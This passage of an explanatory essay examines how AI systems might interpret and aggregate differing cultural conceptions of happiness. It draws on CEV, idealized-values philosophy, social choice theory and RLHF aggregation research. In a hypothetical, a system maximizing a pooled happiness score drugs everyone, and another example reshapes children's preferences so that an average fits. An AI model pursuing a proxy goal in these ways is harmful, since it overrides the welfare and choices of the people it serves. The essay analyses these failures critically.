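| Term | What it measures | In the care homes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | Mr Kang might want the hills or the quiet, depending on which old friend visits first |
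| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Mrs Mori complains about the noise when there is singing and about the silence when there isn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person now | Dorothy would agree at once to a check of the phone line, but might need months to accept that she should stop waiting |

Yudkowsky thinks all three should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against doing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A care-home system that followed this rule would be slow to impose serenity on Mrs Mori for her own eventual good, but quick to cancel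 a programme that residents would predictably regret.

Yudkowsky is even stricter about people who help their friends. He says they shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. His proposal itself concerns humankind as a whole, and he suggests that it should produce a few background rules instead of a plan for every detail of people's lives. A system that runs a lounge is closer to the helpful friend than to that proposal.

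In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that there is one thing a person would want after ideal reflection. If a robot's goal were written down in one place, its designers could give it more knowledge without changing the goal. Human wishes can't be separated out so cleanly, so the process of reflection has to produce the goal, and different processes may produce different ones. For example, someone might become an egoist after reading a certain novel, and it is unclear whether ideal reflection should include reading it.

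Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process:

- Philosophers could choose it without consulting the person, but then their own values enter. They usually picture someone reflecting in a cool hour, and Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hot one.
- The person's present views about how to reflect could decide. Those views may conflict, and nothing would check them for mistakes.
- The views the person would hold after ideal reflection could decide. This is circular, and a brainwashed person might also approve of the process that produced them.

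His question about the cool hour matters a great deal when the choice is between excitement and calm. A system that asked Mrs Mori to reflect in a silent room might have determined her answer by choosing that room, much as the recording in Mogilner and colleagues' experiment changed how young people defined happiness.

Different idealization processes might still agree on a lot. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so some choices would be mistakes for him. Agreement across humanity is less likely. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain mathematical pattern dies out. Where the idealized selves disagree, Carlsmith treats them as advisers and leaves the choice to the actual person. Mr Kang would therefore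 get good information, a trial outing and time to think, and then decide for himself.

### Whatever dominates the training data

If nobody chooses a conception, the system will probably extend whichever one its training text and human raters made most prominent. The best argument for allowing this is that no small group imposes its philosophy, and the text contains the words of far more people than any survey could reach.

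But how often an idea appears in text depends on who writes. The sentences in the blog study came mostly from young people, and none of the three residents is likely to have kept a blog. Judging by how chatbots behave now, the assistants would probably greet everyone brightly, which would suit Mrs Mori by luck. A defender could answer that the same text includes Epicurus and Zhuangzi, so a system could learn the whole disagreement from it. That is true and useful, but the system would still need a reason other than popularity in the training data to act on one side.

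### The extremes

In an ordinary week, these answers differ mainly over Sunday's phone call and the music in the lounge, but they differ far more if the system can keep a person in any state indefinitely without exhaustion or illness.

Unbroken excitement goes beyond what most people who value excitement say they want. Mrs Mori was glad that her bar closed every night, and probably not only because she was tired. On Tsai's account, excitement helps people act on their surroundings, so it would be of no use to a resident who is permanently elated and has nothing to do. She might well approve of that state once she was in it. Carlsmith imagines machines whose users regularly come to see bliss as the highest good, and asks whether they have learned something or become addicted. Their approval doesn't show which, because the machine would produce it in either case. Asking Mrs Mori beforehand,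 with a full description, would be more informative, and she would probably refuse.

Unbroken calm has better philosophical support. The Epicureans defined happiness as tranquillity, and the Confucian philosopher Mencius admired an "unmoved mind". But they expected people to become calm by losing false fears or by living well, not by being sedated, and Zhuangzi's ideal wanderer is energetic and engaged as well as at ease. Mr Kang also probably would not want to be calm at his brother's funeral. The Stoic Epictetus might have approved of such calm, since he advised people to remember, when they embrace a wife or child, that they are embracing a mortal. But most people who told Gallup they wanted a calm life presumably did not mean they wanted to be calm when a relative died.

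Suppose Dorothy's circumstances are perfect, in that she is rich and healthy and her son visits every week, but she feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-being* allows that philosophers can call a life happy even if the person was usually miserable, but describes this usage as uncommon. People who use one word for luck and happiness could call Dorothy lucky and still think something had gone badly wrong. The Estonian dictionary definition suggests this, because it describes a lucky person as having a reason to be glad, and Dorothy has a reason but isn't glad.

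Reflection can also lead to a strange ideal. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being tells him that the result is "kind of like happiness" but probably not conscious. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he became that being. On Yudkowsky's scale, the wish is too distant to act on yet.

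Much of the trouble comes from maximizing. Tiberius and Li point out that ancient Greek and Chinese philosophers used happiness to think about how to live their own lives and didn't treat it as a quantity to increase without limit. Bentham and Mill made it a target for actions that affect everyone. When Mr Kang says that he wants a calm life, he is describing how he wants to live, as the ancients did. A system that responds by supplying as much calm as possible treats calm the way Bentham treated happiness, as something to maximize.

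### Whether the older meaning has authority

The fact that "happy" once meant lucky does not show that happiness really is good fortune and that modern speakers have forgotten it. Words change meaning, and calling someone "nice" today does not imply that they are foolish, even though the word once meant that.

An older meaning does matter for interpreting old documents. Haybron thinks that Thomas Jefferson's "pursuit of happiness" probably referred to well-being, and a reader who took it to mean good moods would misunderstand Jefferson. If someone had left money in 1850 for the happiness of the elderly in Chicago, the trustees would need to know how people used the word then to establish what the donor wanted. Knowing the 1850 usage would not help them work out what is good for Dorothy.

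Old usage can also preserve a good idea. The classicist Julia Annas prefers to translate *eudaimonia* as "happiness" because, she argues, ancient and modern people start from the same idea of a conventionally successful life that the person finds satisfactory. Happiness may include both circumstances and satisfaction, but the case for this depends on examples like Dorothy's imitation son, which would be just as persuasive if "happy" had always meant cheerful.

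### Whether variation proves relativism

Some psychologists have concluded from cultural differences that there is no universal notion of well-being. Tiberius replied in *Cultural differences and philosophical accounts of well-being* (2004) by distinguishing the formal analysis of what well-being is from substantive accounts of what it consists in. She argues that these cultural differences don't undermine the formal analysis and often bear on substantive accounts less directly than people assume.

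The care homes show that one standard can lead to different recommendations. If what is good for people everywhere is what they would want after reflection, the right recommendation could still be karaoke for Mrs Mori and hills for Mr Kang.

The relativist also needs the premise that a culture's beliefs about welfare are true for its members because they hold them. Cultures have disagreed about the causes of disease, and nobody concludes that the causes differed. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors can test their theories in ways that philosophers of welfare can't. Long disagreement among thoughtful people should therefore make a developer less confident in any particular list of goods, but it doesn't follow that each list is correct in its own country. Relativism would also make it hard to criticize a society for teaching some of its members to expect very little, as Nussbaum wanted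 to do.

Tiberius has since offered an explanation of why disagreement about well-being lasts. According to *Happy immoralists and satisfied loners*, the Australian National University's announcement of her talk, people who disagree about whether someone without friends can live well are taking perspectives that serve different practical interests. Suppose Mr Kang wants to eat alone. A nurse deciding whether to worry has reason to use a general standard, because isolated people often do badly. Mr Kang has reason to use his own standard when deciding where to sit. A system that advised the nurse and also served Mr Kang would need both. The general standard would give the nurse a reason to check on him, but his own would determine where he eats.

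## What averaging across cultures produces

Mr Kang can choose his own table, but if he picks the music for the dining room, everyone else there will hear it too. When people want different things and a system can supply only one, averaging seems like the fair solution, but people use the word for at least three different operations.

- Averaging ideals: the system asks each person how much arousal they would like and takes the mean of the answers.
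- Adding rewards: a reward function gives every possible outcome a score. The system writes one for each person or culture, adds them up and picks the outcome with the highest total.
- Pooling labels: people mark examples as "happy" or "not happy", and the system trains on all the labels together, as if everyone had answered the same question.

Averaging ideals and adding rewards both need a common scale, such as arousal, and pooled labels may not have one. Kari, the lottery winner, is miserable, while Ola is contented despite years of bad luck. If half the labellers use "happy" in its fortune sense and half in its feeling sense, Kari and Ola will each get the label from half of them, and a system trained on the result will score both at 0.5. That score reflects the share of labellers who used each sense, not a moderate level of happiness in either person. Kari's score would rise if the company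 hired more people who use the fortune sense.

A system that maximized the pooled score would also favour whichever sense of "happiness" takes fewer resources to satisfy. Suppose lifting someone's mood with a drug takes 1 unit of resources, putting their life in order takes 10, and each adds 0.5 to the score. With limited resources, the system would drug everyone before it improved anyone's circumstances. It would do the same if 80% of the labellers meant good fortune, because the drug would still add 0.2 per unit and improving circumstances only 0.08. Asking labellers which sense they mean would let the system learn the two concepts separately, though it would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

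### The midpoint between elation and serenity

A small example shows what happens when a system adds rewards. Put arousal on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that one group most enjoys a level of 0.2 (calm) and an equally large group most enjoys 0.8 (excitement). The value of a level *a* to someone whose ideal is *p* is

value = exp(−(*a* − *p*)² / 2*s*²)

This equals 1 at the person's ideal and falls on both sides in a bell shape. The width *s* is the person's tolerance, so when *s* is large, a small departure from the ideal barely lowers the value.

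| Tolerance *s* | Value of the midpoint to each group | Level with the highest average | Average value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.50 |

If people are tolerant, the midpoint serves both groups well. If they are choosy, it is nearly worthless to both, and the system gets the highest average by choosing 0.2 or 0.8, which gives one group everything it wants and the other almost nothing. The best choice changes at *s* = 0.3, half the distance between the two ideals.

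Now let the calm group make up 60% of the population. With *s* = 0.5, the best level moves from 0.5 to about 0.41, which is worth 0.92 to the majority and 0.74 to the minority. With *s* = 0.1, it moves all the way to 0.2, and the minority gets nothing. A majority of 51% would have the same effect, so a few new arrivals could switch the whole population from serenity to elation. (A worst-case rule, which looks only at the worse-off group, would choose the midpoint and leave both groups with 0.01, while a Pareto rule, which excludes only levels that some other level beats for everyone, would allow anything from 0.2 to 0.8.)

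Taking turns is often better than using the midpoint or letting one group get its way every night. If the level is 0.2 on half of all evenings and 0.8 on the others, choosy people in both groups average 0.50. The total is the same as when one group always gets its way, so a system that only adds rewards would rate the two equally. Tolerant people would average 0.74 from turns, less than the 0.84 they get from the midpoint.

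The ideals of real cultures mostly overlap rather than forming two separate camps. But *s* describes how much a person minds missing their own ideal, and the Affect Valuation Index records only the preferred amount. People probably mind missing their ideal less for an evening than for a lifetime. If so, a compromise that works well in an ordinary assistant could be worthless to nearly everyone in a system that controls more of their lives.

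### Armstrong's measure of divergence

Armstrong's formula for detecting when candidate extensions have come apart is

divergence = Σ *f*(*r*)*m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*)*r*)

Each *r* is a candidate reward function. Its weight, *f*(*r*), is larger when *r* is simple and fits the training data closely. *m*(*r*) is the highest expected value of *r* that the system could achieve by pursuing *r* alone. The left-hand term adds up what the system could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately, and the right-hand term is the most it could achieve by pursuing the weighted mixture. The difference is never negative. When it passes some threshold, Armstrong would have the system conclude that its goal has splintered.

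If the candidates are calm and excitement, each with a weight of 0.5 (the weights are normalized to add up to 1), the left-hand term is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The divergence is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 for *s* = 0.5 and 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for *s* = 0.1. It is correctly larger in the second case, which is more worrying.

The divergence measure works less well with unequal weights. If 95% of people want calm, 5% want excitement and everyone is choosy, the divergence is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the compromise that gave everyone 0.84 but miss this case, in which one person in twenty gets nothing. A low figure makes sense when 5% is the probability that an unlikely reading of the goal is correct, which is closer to what Armstrong had in mind, but much less so when 5% is a share of the population.

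### Mean, median and mode

The best single point depends on how quickly a miss gets worse as it gets larger. Suppose five residents would like the lounge at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Cost of missing someone's ideal | Best single point | In the lounge |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square of the distance | Mean | 0.46 |
| Grows in proportion to the distance | Median | 0.3 |
| Is the same for any miss, however small | Mode | 0.2 |

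The shape of the bell curve explains why the arousal example changes so much as *s* shrinks. Near the top of the curve, reward falls roughly with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, so when people are tolerant, their summed reward peaks close to the mean of their ideals. When the curve is very narrow, even a small miss earns almost no reward, so the sum peaks near the most common ideal.

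Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one best level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median then wins a majority vote against any alternative. In the lounge, three of the five residents would vote for 0.3 over any higher level, and three would vote for it over any lower level.

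The median also gives people no reason to lie. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) offers this as a justification for the median's central role. If the resident who wants 0.7 claims to want 1.0, the mean rises from 0.46 to 0.52, but the median stays at 0.3. That resident could shift the median only by claiming to want less than 0.3, which would move it further from 0.7.

But if 51 people want 0.2 and 49 want 0.8, the median is 0.2, so using the median protects a minority no better than adding rewards does. Preferences also may not be single-peaked. Someone might enjoy a loud party and a silent room but hate background music.

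Voting gets harder still when the options are whole conceptions of happiness and not points on a line. Suppose three equal groups rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excitement | Calm | Good fortune |
| B | Calm | Good fortune | Excitement |
| C | Good fortune | Excitement | Calm |

Excitement beats calm by two groups to one, calm beats good fortune, and good fortune beats excitement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. If a system chose a conception of happiness by majority votes between pairs, the result would depend on which pair it put to the vote last.

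### Who counts, and on what scale

"Averaging across cultures" can mean giving equal weight to each person, each nation or each language. Imagine a nation of 60 million people who want calm, and two nations that share a language and have 20 million people each, all of whom want excitement. Everyone is choosy (*s* = 0.1).

| Unit counted | For calm | For excitement | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
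| Person | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Nation | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Language | 1 | 1 | A tie |

Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats all voters equally. Counting nations rather than people violates anonymity, because each citizen of a small nation here has three times the influence of a citizen of the large one. Someone who thinks cultures have value beyond that of their members might accept this, but a system meant to promote people's welfare would need a reason to weight people unequally.

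Whether we count nations or people matters in real data too. If favourable circumstances don't count as luck, 22 of the 30 nations in the dictionary study include luck in their definitions of happiness, but China, India and the United States don't. These three have about 3.2 billion people, more than any other 22 nations combined, so the large majority of nations that include luck have a minority of the population. However, dictionary definitions don't necessarily reflect how people in those nations think of happiness.

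Adding rewards also assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same for everyone. In the arousal example, doubling all the calm group's scores would have the same effect as doubling the group's size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. If he was right, the sum of their rewards is meaningless too. Amartya Sen replied that someone judging social welfare, unlike someone running an election, may be justified in using comparable measures of how well people are doing.

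Developers could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, but then a person who barely cares about the music would have as much influence as someone it keeps awake. According to a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, total utility in a choice between two options is highest when each vote's weight is proportional to the voter's stake. But to measure stakes, the system would need the comparisons between people that Arrow rejected.

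The mean of people's ideals depends on the scale. The mean of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5. If researchers squared every reading, which keeps all the levels in the same order, the ideals would become 0.04 and 0.64, and their mean would be 0.34, or about 0.58 on the original scale. With an odd number of people, the median would be the same person's ideal on both scales.

### Preference training as a vote

Chatbot developers usually train on preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit one set of scores to comparisons from many people rather than writing down reward functions and adding them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people differ in ways the system can't see, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average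 chance of winning a comparison, taken over all the answers, with a comparison against itself counting as one half.

The proof depends on how the fitting works. The system gives each answer *a* a score *û*(*a*) and assumes that people prefer *a* to *b* with probability *σ*(*û*(*a*) − *û*(*b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each answer,

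Σ *σ*(*û*(*a*) − *û*(*b*)) = Σ P(*a* beats *b*)

where both sums run over the other answers *b*. The predicted wins on the left match the actual wins on the right. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the scores have to put the answers in the same order as their total wins.

Suppose 60% of users like excitement and 40% like calm, and an assistant can suggest three birthday plans.

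| Plan | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Dinner | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Tea at home | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The party beats each of the other plans 60% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57. The assistant learns to suggest it, even though dinner would have given people nearly twice as much welfare on average.

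Better analysis of the same comparisons can't fix this. If the excitement group valued the three plans at 1.0, 0.1 and 0, and the calm group at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, every comparison would come out as before, but the party really would have the highest average (0.76). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone when such differences are hidden.

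They also show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for an option with its rank among all the options. This keeps a few people with extreme demands from dominating, but it also ignores strong needs. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to say little about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else.

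If the hidden differences affect every option equally, like random noise, the Borda count and the average value rank the options in the same order. Cultural ideals are unlikely to affect every option equally. For example, the two groups above disagree far more about the party than about dinner.

The result also depends on which options are listed. If a slightly worse dinner is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original one, the original dinner's Borda count rises to 0.63 and the party's to 0.58. Dinner now wins because of an option that nobody would choose. In preference training, the options are usually answers written by a model, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce can affect whose ideal wins.

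Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With the original three plans, if the calm group pretended to prefer dinner to tea, dinner would score 0.63 and beat the party. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes estimating each rater's reward function separately and combining the estimates with medians, which leaves raters little to gain from misreporting.

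The same theory covers pooled labels, and Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on real ones. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They trained scoring models on the harmlessness labels, the helpfulness labels, or both, then gave each model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, the one trained only on helpfulness labels in 52%, and the one trained on both in 25%, a rate that matches neither set of labels.

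Their remedy is to learn a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were mixed. Developers could treat a similar drop in a set of "happy" labels as a sign that people meant different things by the word, though they couldn't learn from the drop what those meanings were.

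### How much the vote can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large such losses can get. They say that RLHF serves a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could give people to the average value the method gives them. In the birthday example, the ratio is 0.66/0.36, or about 1.8.

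They assume, more realistically, that people sometimes choose the option they like less. A number *β* measures how reliably choices follow preferences. With *β* = 5, someone who values one answer 0.5 more than another picks it 92% of the time. If the difference is twice as large, at 1.0, they pick it 99% of the time, so the choices look almost the same.

Because of this, some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

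(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*)

For *β* = 5 this limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get roughly 40% of the possible average value. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when *β* is large, and it can get exponentially worse as *β* grows under the usual requirement that the trained model stay close to the original.

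Haghtalab also worked on *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which replies to this paper. It caps the learned scores and finds that the exponential loss disappears if the compared answers come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs. When the distributions differ, some extra loss is unavoidable but moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The result is therefore more useful to a developer who collects fresh comparisons of its own model's answers than to one who reuses an old dataset. The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", suggests, since the worst-case loss still grows in proportion to *β*.

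An average can also be good even when some people get very little. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines how the losses arise for particular participants and groups, which a population-wide average can't show.

### Serving each person separately

All these losses come from giving everyone the same thing, and most feelings don't require that. Two people on the same train can listen to different music, and an assistant can be lively with one user and quiet with another. In the arousal example, serving each person's own ideal gives everyone a value of 1. When the weights are shares of the population, Armstrong's divergence equals what people gain this way, which is 0.16 if they are tolerant and 0.50 if they are choosy. Averaging may therefore be the wrong answer to most cultural disagreement about how to feel.

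*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a similar example. Two equally common types of user are offered two answers, and each type values only one, different from the other type's. Any single policy gives users an average value of 0.5, while a policy tailored to each type gives them 1. The paper's method learns a mixture of answers for each group of users and blends the mixtures for someone who belongs to several groups, such as older people and parents.

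They tried it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion for six overlapping groups and looked at the worst-served group each time.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Tailored to groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally likely, no training | 1.12 |
| One policy for everyone (Nash learning) | 1.28 |

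Training one policy for everyone improved the average but left the worst-served group worse off than if the coffees had been handed out at random.

Tailoring to groups helps only if group membership predicts what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, tailoring does no better in the worst case than a single policy. The questionnaires suggest that culture alone barely predicts ideal excitement. Tailoring to small groups also takes more data. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons overall as it does for the whole population.

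Tailoring settles disagreements between people, but not doubts about what one person means. If Ola asks to be happier and the system can't tell whether he means luckier or more content, it has to ask him, because it can't give each meaning to a different person. Tailoring also can't supply the company that some pleasures need. Mrs Mori could have all the karaoke she wanted through headphones, but she would have nobody to sing with.

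### Settings that people have to share

A station concourse can have only one noise level at a time. Designers can often avoid a compromise by dividing the space, as railways do with quiet carriages, or the week, as the care home could with a karaoke night. Where neither is possible, the median preference is a reasonable choice for something people want in moderation, such as the liveliness of a square. It would be a poor way to place a nightclub that every resident wants as far from home as possible. A system that plans public spaces would also need to know who uses them, because the people who already come to a loud square are those who like the noise.

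An AI model's default behaviour is another shared setting, since an assistant has to greet new users in some tone before it knows anything about them. If users can easily adjust the tone and mind a large error more than a small one, the median is a sensible default. If they leave for good whenever the first reply feels wrong, the company will keep the most users with the mode, which may mean abandoning everyone else. Asking new users a brief question would often be better than either. Many people never change a default, so a system shouldn't assume that someone who kept the tone chose it.

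Raising children is the hardest case, because a young child doesn't yet have a settled ideal to serve. Children who had just heard an exciting story preferred exciting activities, so a system that chose bedtime stories to match a child's tastes would partly be matching tastes it had created. Parents could choose instead, but their children still share classrooms with children whose families want something else.

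If schools everywhere used moderately lively stories, at 0.5 on the arousal scale, and each generation's ideals moved a fifth of the way towards that level, the gap between the calm and excited groups would shrink from 0.6 to just under 0.2 in five generations. Even choosy people would then get the highest average value from the midpoint, and the candidates would hardly diverge by Armstrong's measure. The system would have made the average correct by changing what people want. If schools instead read children some exciting stories and some calm ones, the children would get to know both ideals, and fewer might drift to the middle.
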